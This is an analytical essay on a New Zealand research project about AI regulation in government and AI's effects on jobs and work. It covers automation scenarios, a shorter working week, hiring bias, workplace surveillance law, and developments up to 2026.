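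The Public Service AI Framework of 2025 again relied on principles and guidance and did not add a regulator. It covered AI in the public service generally, not just the class of predictive models that the team had defined. News of a Law Commission review of government AI use followed in April 2026. A regulator with power over departments would probably need legislation, which the Commission can recommend but only Parliament can pass.

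In August 2026 the Human Rights Commission (2026) called for an approach to AI based on human rights and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the founding treaty between Māori and the Crown. It said that existing law provides strong foundations. Gavaghan and colleagues had largely accepted this in 2019 but doubted whether anyone would enforce the law.

The idea of a regulator returned before the November 2026 election. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reported in September that the Labour Party would create an AI office and an online safety regulator, and give the public service "clear expectations". Those expectations sound closer to the report's guidelines than to its power of refusal.

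Not all practice inside government has moved towards more control. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment had stopped work on an AI policy in March. That same month, the ministry received advice to expand AI "across all common processes" and first tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters. Staff had raised concerns about governance, risk assessment and Māori control of data, but the ministry did not tell them it had dropped the policy. The 2019 scheme depended on each agency reviewing its own tools before the regulator saw them, which is harder for a ministry that has stopped work on its AI policy.

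## Phase 2: AI, jobs and work

Phase 2 shifted the project's focus from government departments to workplaces of every kind. Its 25 recommendations cover matters including the length of the working week and the rules for job advertisements.

The team started with the employment roundtables that Liddicoat organised in Oxford and Dunedin in 2018 and 2019. Gavaghan and colleagues thanked 43 people for taking part, nearly three times as many as in Phase 1. They included a former Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, someone from the International Labour Organisation, civil servants, employment lawyers, health researchers, and staff from companies that sell translation and legal software. Workers were much less well represented. Going by the listed affiliations, one participant came from the New Zealand Council of Trade Unions and nobody came from a warehouse, call centre or ride-hailing firm.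 Most of the report's evidence on what it is like to work under an algorithm comes from overseas studies, many about Uber and Amazon.

The report came out in May 2021, six months later than the New Zealand Law Foundation had expected. Neither the report nor the Law Foundation's notice announcing it, *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021), explains the delay. The report discusses a European Union proposal of mid-December 2020, so the authors were still writing after the expected date.

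Covid-19 clearly influenced what they wrote. Their chapter on the value of work opens with the lockdowns, when many office workers kept their jobs and worked from home while people in hospitality and tourism lost their income. The authors thought the crisis had made New Zealanders more willing to consider a four-day week or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). But they concluded that the pandemic had cost too much for a basic income to be realistic for now.

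### Scenarios instead of forecasts

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made the best-known forecast of the period in 2013, when they estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Later studies, using different methods, gave figures of 14%, 9% and 5%.

Gavaghan and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to what each study counted. Frey and Osborne treated a whole job as at risk if software could do part of it. If software took over the routine transactions that fill half of a bank clerk's day, their method would class the job as at risk. A study that counts tasks would find that half of the job remains, and the clerk might spend the freed time on loans. Bank clerks still exist, although their work has changed a great deal since 1980.

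Researchers lacked good data on how the skills in each occupation change and on when software replaces a skill or makes it more useful, so a better method would not have solved the problem. The authors compared the task to predicting, at the start of the twentieth century, which jobs electricity would create.

They made one forecast of their own, that mass unemployment was unlikely. They argued that being out of work is so costly that most people will take a bad job instead. This argument is incomplete, because a person's willingness to take a bad job does not mean anyone will offer one. However, their main worry was that displaced people would end up in worse jobs, which could happen without mass unemployment.

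In place of numbers they offered three scenarios, and expected New Zealand to get some mixture of them. They did not work an occupation through all three, but a call centre with 100 staff is a useful example. Suppose that a chatbot can handle half the calls:

- **Enabling.** The company keeps all 100 people, who now spend their time on the harder calls. It uses the extra capacity to win more customers, and pay rises.
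- **Replacing onshore.** The company dismisses 50 people, many of whom move into lower-paid work. The company and the chatbot's developer are both New Zealand firms, so the government can tax the extra profit and use it to help the people who lost out.
- **Replacing offshore.** The company dismisses the same 50 people but rents the chatbot from an American firm, so much of the saving leaves the country as fees.

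The software could be identical in all three cases. A commercial decision separates the first from the others, and the authors thought many firms would find it safer to cut staff than to look for new customers. The second and third are equally bad for the person dismissed, but in the third New Zealand has less money to redistribute.

Gavaghan and colleagues proposed a larger sovereign wealth fund for the offshore scenario, so that the public would own shares in foreign companies that are hard to tax. The New Zealand Superannuation Fund had returned an average of 9.6% a year since 2003, which makes this a reasonable hedge. They also wanted support for local AI companies, particularly in social networking, and suggested that the state might set some up, as it had done in banking with Kiwibank. This is less convincing, since they also said companies like Facebook and Google held so much data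 that New Zealand firms would find it very hard to compete.

The authors did not say how likely each scenario was or which statistics would show that one was happening, so even a minister who agreed with them would not know how much to spend preparing for each.

### The shorter working week

The authors argued that if AI saves labour, New Zealanders could take some of the benefit as free time. New Zealanders worked an average of 1,779 hours a year, compared with 1,363 in Germany, and about 15% of them worked more than 50 hours a week. The authors also argued that a shorter week would share out good jobs if AI made them scarce. The Labour government had made a similar argument for the forty-hour week in 1936.

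The direct evidence came from company trials. A New Zealand financial firm moved to a four-day week without losing productivity, and Microsoft's Japanese office reported a 40% increase. One explanation is that office workers spend a significant part of the day on activities that produce very little, and can drop those first.

This does not work for nurses or bus drivers, who have to be present to do their jobs. Ten nurses working five shifts each a week cover 50 shifts. If they work four each, they cover 40, and the hospital needs two and a half more nurses to fill the gap. If weekly pay stays the same, the wage bill rises by 25%. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore wanted the government to subsidise shorter hours in these jobs, so that nurses would get the same day off as office workers. They pointed out that the subsidy would also create jobs.

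Their model was Kurzarbeit, a German scheme in which employers cut hours during a downturn and the state pays workers 60% of their normal income for the lost time. A nurse who gave up one day in five on those terms would keep 92% of her pay. But Maclaurin said in the New Zealand Law Foundation's notice that workers should keep the same level of pay, which would cost more. Kurzarbeit is also meant for periods when there is less work. A hospital would still have as many patients, so someone would also have to pay for replacement nurses.

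The authors did not estimate the cost, saying only that it would be much less than that of a basic income and that better health would offset some of it. They did not explain where the extra nurses would come from. The subsidy would be hardest to afford in the offshore scenario, when good jobs are scarce and the profits have gone abroad.

The trials are weak evidence for a national policy, since they were small and the companies had chosen to take part. They also provide little evidence about AI, because they succeeded by getting people to waste less time. That may be a good reason to shorten the office week anyway, but it does not show that AI would make a shorter week affordable in hospitals. The authors recommended only that New Zealand "consider" the change as AI advances. The Foundation's notice led with this recommendation, although 13 of the 25 concern hiring, management and surveillance.

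### Hiring, managing and watching workers

These recommendations are more practical, partly because New Zealand already had much of the law it needed. The Human Rights Act 1993 bans discrimination in recruitment, including rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without good reason. It covers recruitment agencies as well as employers and does not require proof of intent.

As with government algorithms, it is hard to find out whether discrimination has happened. In one American study, Google showed advertisements for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000 to simulated male users 1,852 times and to simulated female users 318 times. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible. Gavaghan and colleagues thought that the Act probably covered this kind of targeting, but no New Zealand court had tested the point.

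Shortlisting software can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Amazon trained a system on past applicants' CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Software that scores candidates' faces and voices in video interviews may also fail to measure anything relevant to the job. The authors did not think asking for consent was enough protection, because a person who needs the job can hardly refuse.

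The Employment Relations Act 2000 requires employers to act fairly and reasonably towards their staff, and to give them relevant information before making a decision that could end their employment. In *Gilbert v Transfield Services* (2013), the Employment Court ruled a dismissal unjustified partly because the employer had relied on a bought-in psychometric test that it could not explain. An employer who dismissed someone on the basis of an opaque algorithm would have much the same problem, although the case did not involve AI.

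The law on workplace surveillance was weaker. In 2006 the Employment Court ruled against an employer that had introduced fingerprint scanners for timekeeping without properly consulting staff. The Privacy Act 2020 also limits unfair or unreasonably intrusive collection of personal information. But Paul Roth, an Otago law professor who attended the workshops, had found that employers generally won the few reported privacy cases on workplace surveillance. Technology companies reported a 300% increase in sales of monitoring software to New Zealand customers during lockdown.

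The authors' main proposals were:

- **Bias audits.** Makers of hiring software might have to include a function that breaks down its recommendations by demographic group, so that each employer could check its own results.
- **Impact assessments.** Private employers would assess effects on privacy, equality, safety and wellbeing before using these tools, with templates to help smaller firms.
- **A privacy code.** The Privacy Commissioner would consider a code of practice for workplace surveillance. WorkSafe, the health and safety regulator, would consider one too, because constant monitoring can cause psychological harm.
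- **Explanations.** Workers should be able to ask why an algorithm gave them a particular job or shift.

The audits check for bias in the right place, since it often comes from the data and may appear only when a particular company uses the tool. If the software shortlists 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the employer can see a difference that needs explaining. But a small firm with 12 applicants would learn very little from the same breakdown, so someone would need to combine results from many employers.

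In its 2014 guideline, WorkSafe told employers to fence robots off or turn them off when people came near, which makes no sense for robots designed to work next to people. The authors suggested a new code based on an existing international standard.

### Professions and "the human touch"

The last chapter covers people who receive services, mainly patients and legal clients. It raises the same concerns as Phase 1 about accuracy, control, transparency and bias, but the stakes can be higher. When a BBC journalist posed as a 12-year-old reporting sexual abuse, a mental health chatbot replied with a platitude. Gavaghan and colleagues wanted services to be open about when a chatbot hands a conversation to a person and what information it passes on. Their suggested rule requiring bots to identify themselves would apply to activities such as expensive purchases and political campaigns, and they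 thought it would be easy to write. They accepted that people might still fall for a persuasive bot that had identified itself.

In a 2016 survey of 12,000 people in 12 countries, 47% named the loss of the human touch as a disadvantage of AI in healthcare. The authors took this concern seriously but did not think a person is always better. Some elderly people might find it less embarrassing to have a robot help them bathe, and some Māori who feel ashamed of not speaking the Māori language may prefer to practise with a chatbot. It is also fairer to compare AI with a real doctor, who may be overworked and short of sympathy, than with an ideal one. Professionals might come to have a duty to use AI where it is safer or cheaper.

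### The report in 2026

Knott returned to the study in The Spinoff's *Which jobs are most at risk* (June 2026) and stood by its use of scenarios. That approach has held up well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2019 that AI would probably replace most of the jobs people do today, but in May 2026 he said he had overestimated the effect. Even past job losses from AI are hard to count. AI had become the main reason American employers gave for cutting jobs, but Altman and others thought some were using it as an excuse.

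The forecast that mass unemployment was unlikely had also held until then, at least in Australia, where the consulting firm Deloitte found no widespread job losses from AI. However, Deloitte listed more than 80 occupations whose core tasks AI could automate, including call centre workers.

The New Zealand evidence in The Spinoff's article is mostly about attitudes and exposure. In an Ipsos survey, 58% of New Zealanders expected AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years, the highest share in 32 countries. A discussion paper for the Maxim Institute, a New Zealand think tank, used international research to suggest that AI could replace 40–60% of secretarial, administrative and customer service roles. Neither figure measures jobs lost. Nicola Willis, the finance minister, urged public servants to use AI to offset staff cuts in the May 2026 budget. Using AI in this way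 resembles a replacing scenario, but her advice does not show that AI caused the cuts.

Another Deloitte survey is a poor sign for voluntary impact assessments. Only 50% of its New Zealand respondents thought it very or extremely important to balance AI's benefits, risks and ethics, compared with 69% worldwide.

The 2021 account of the technology is out of date. Gavaghan and colleagues described chatbots that followed hand-written scripts and could not manage open-ended conversation, and they expected script-writing to become a new kind of job. ChatGPT, released in 2022, needed no such script. They also treated legal advice tailored to one client as a future possibility, but general-purpose chatbots now answer questions about a person's own circumstances. This makes their distinction between legal information, which anyone may offer, and legal advice, which the law restricts, much more urgent.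 They were right to warn against training large numbers of programmers on the grounds that AI might learn to program, and Deloitte's list also includes programmers.

It is too early to say which scenario New Zealand is in. Knott now says that both replacing scenarios involve "widespread job losses", whereas the report described people moving into lower-value work. He may have been summarising, but the difference affects what to measure. High unemployment would count against the 2021 forecast, but low unemployment would not show that workers were fine, because a former call centre worker who now delivers parcels for less money still counts as employed. To test the report's main concern, researchers would have to follow displaced workers and compare their pay and hours before and after.
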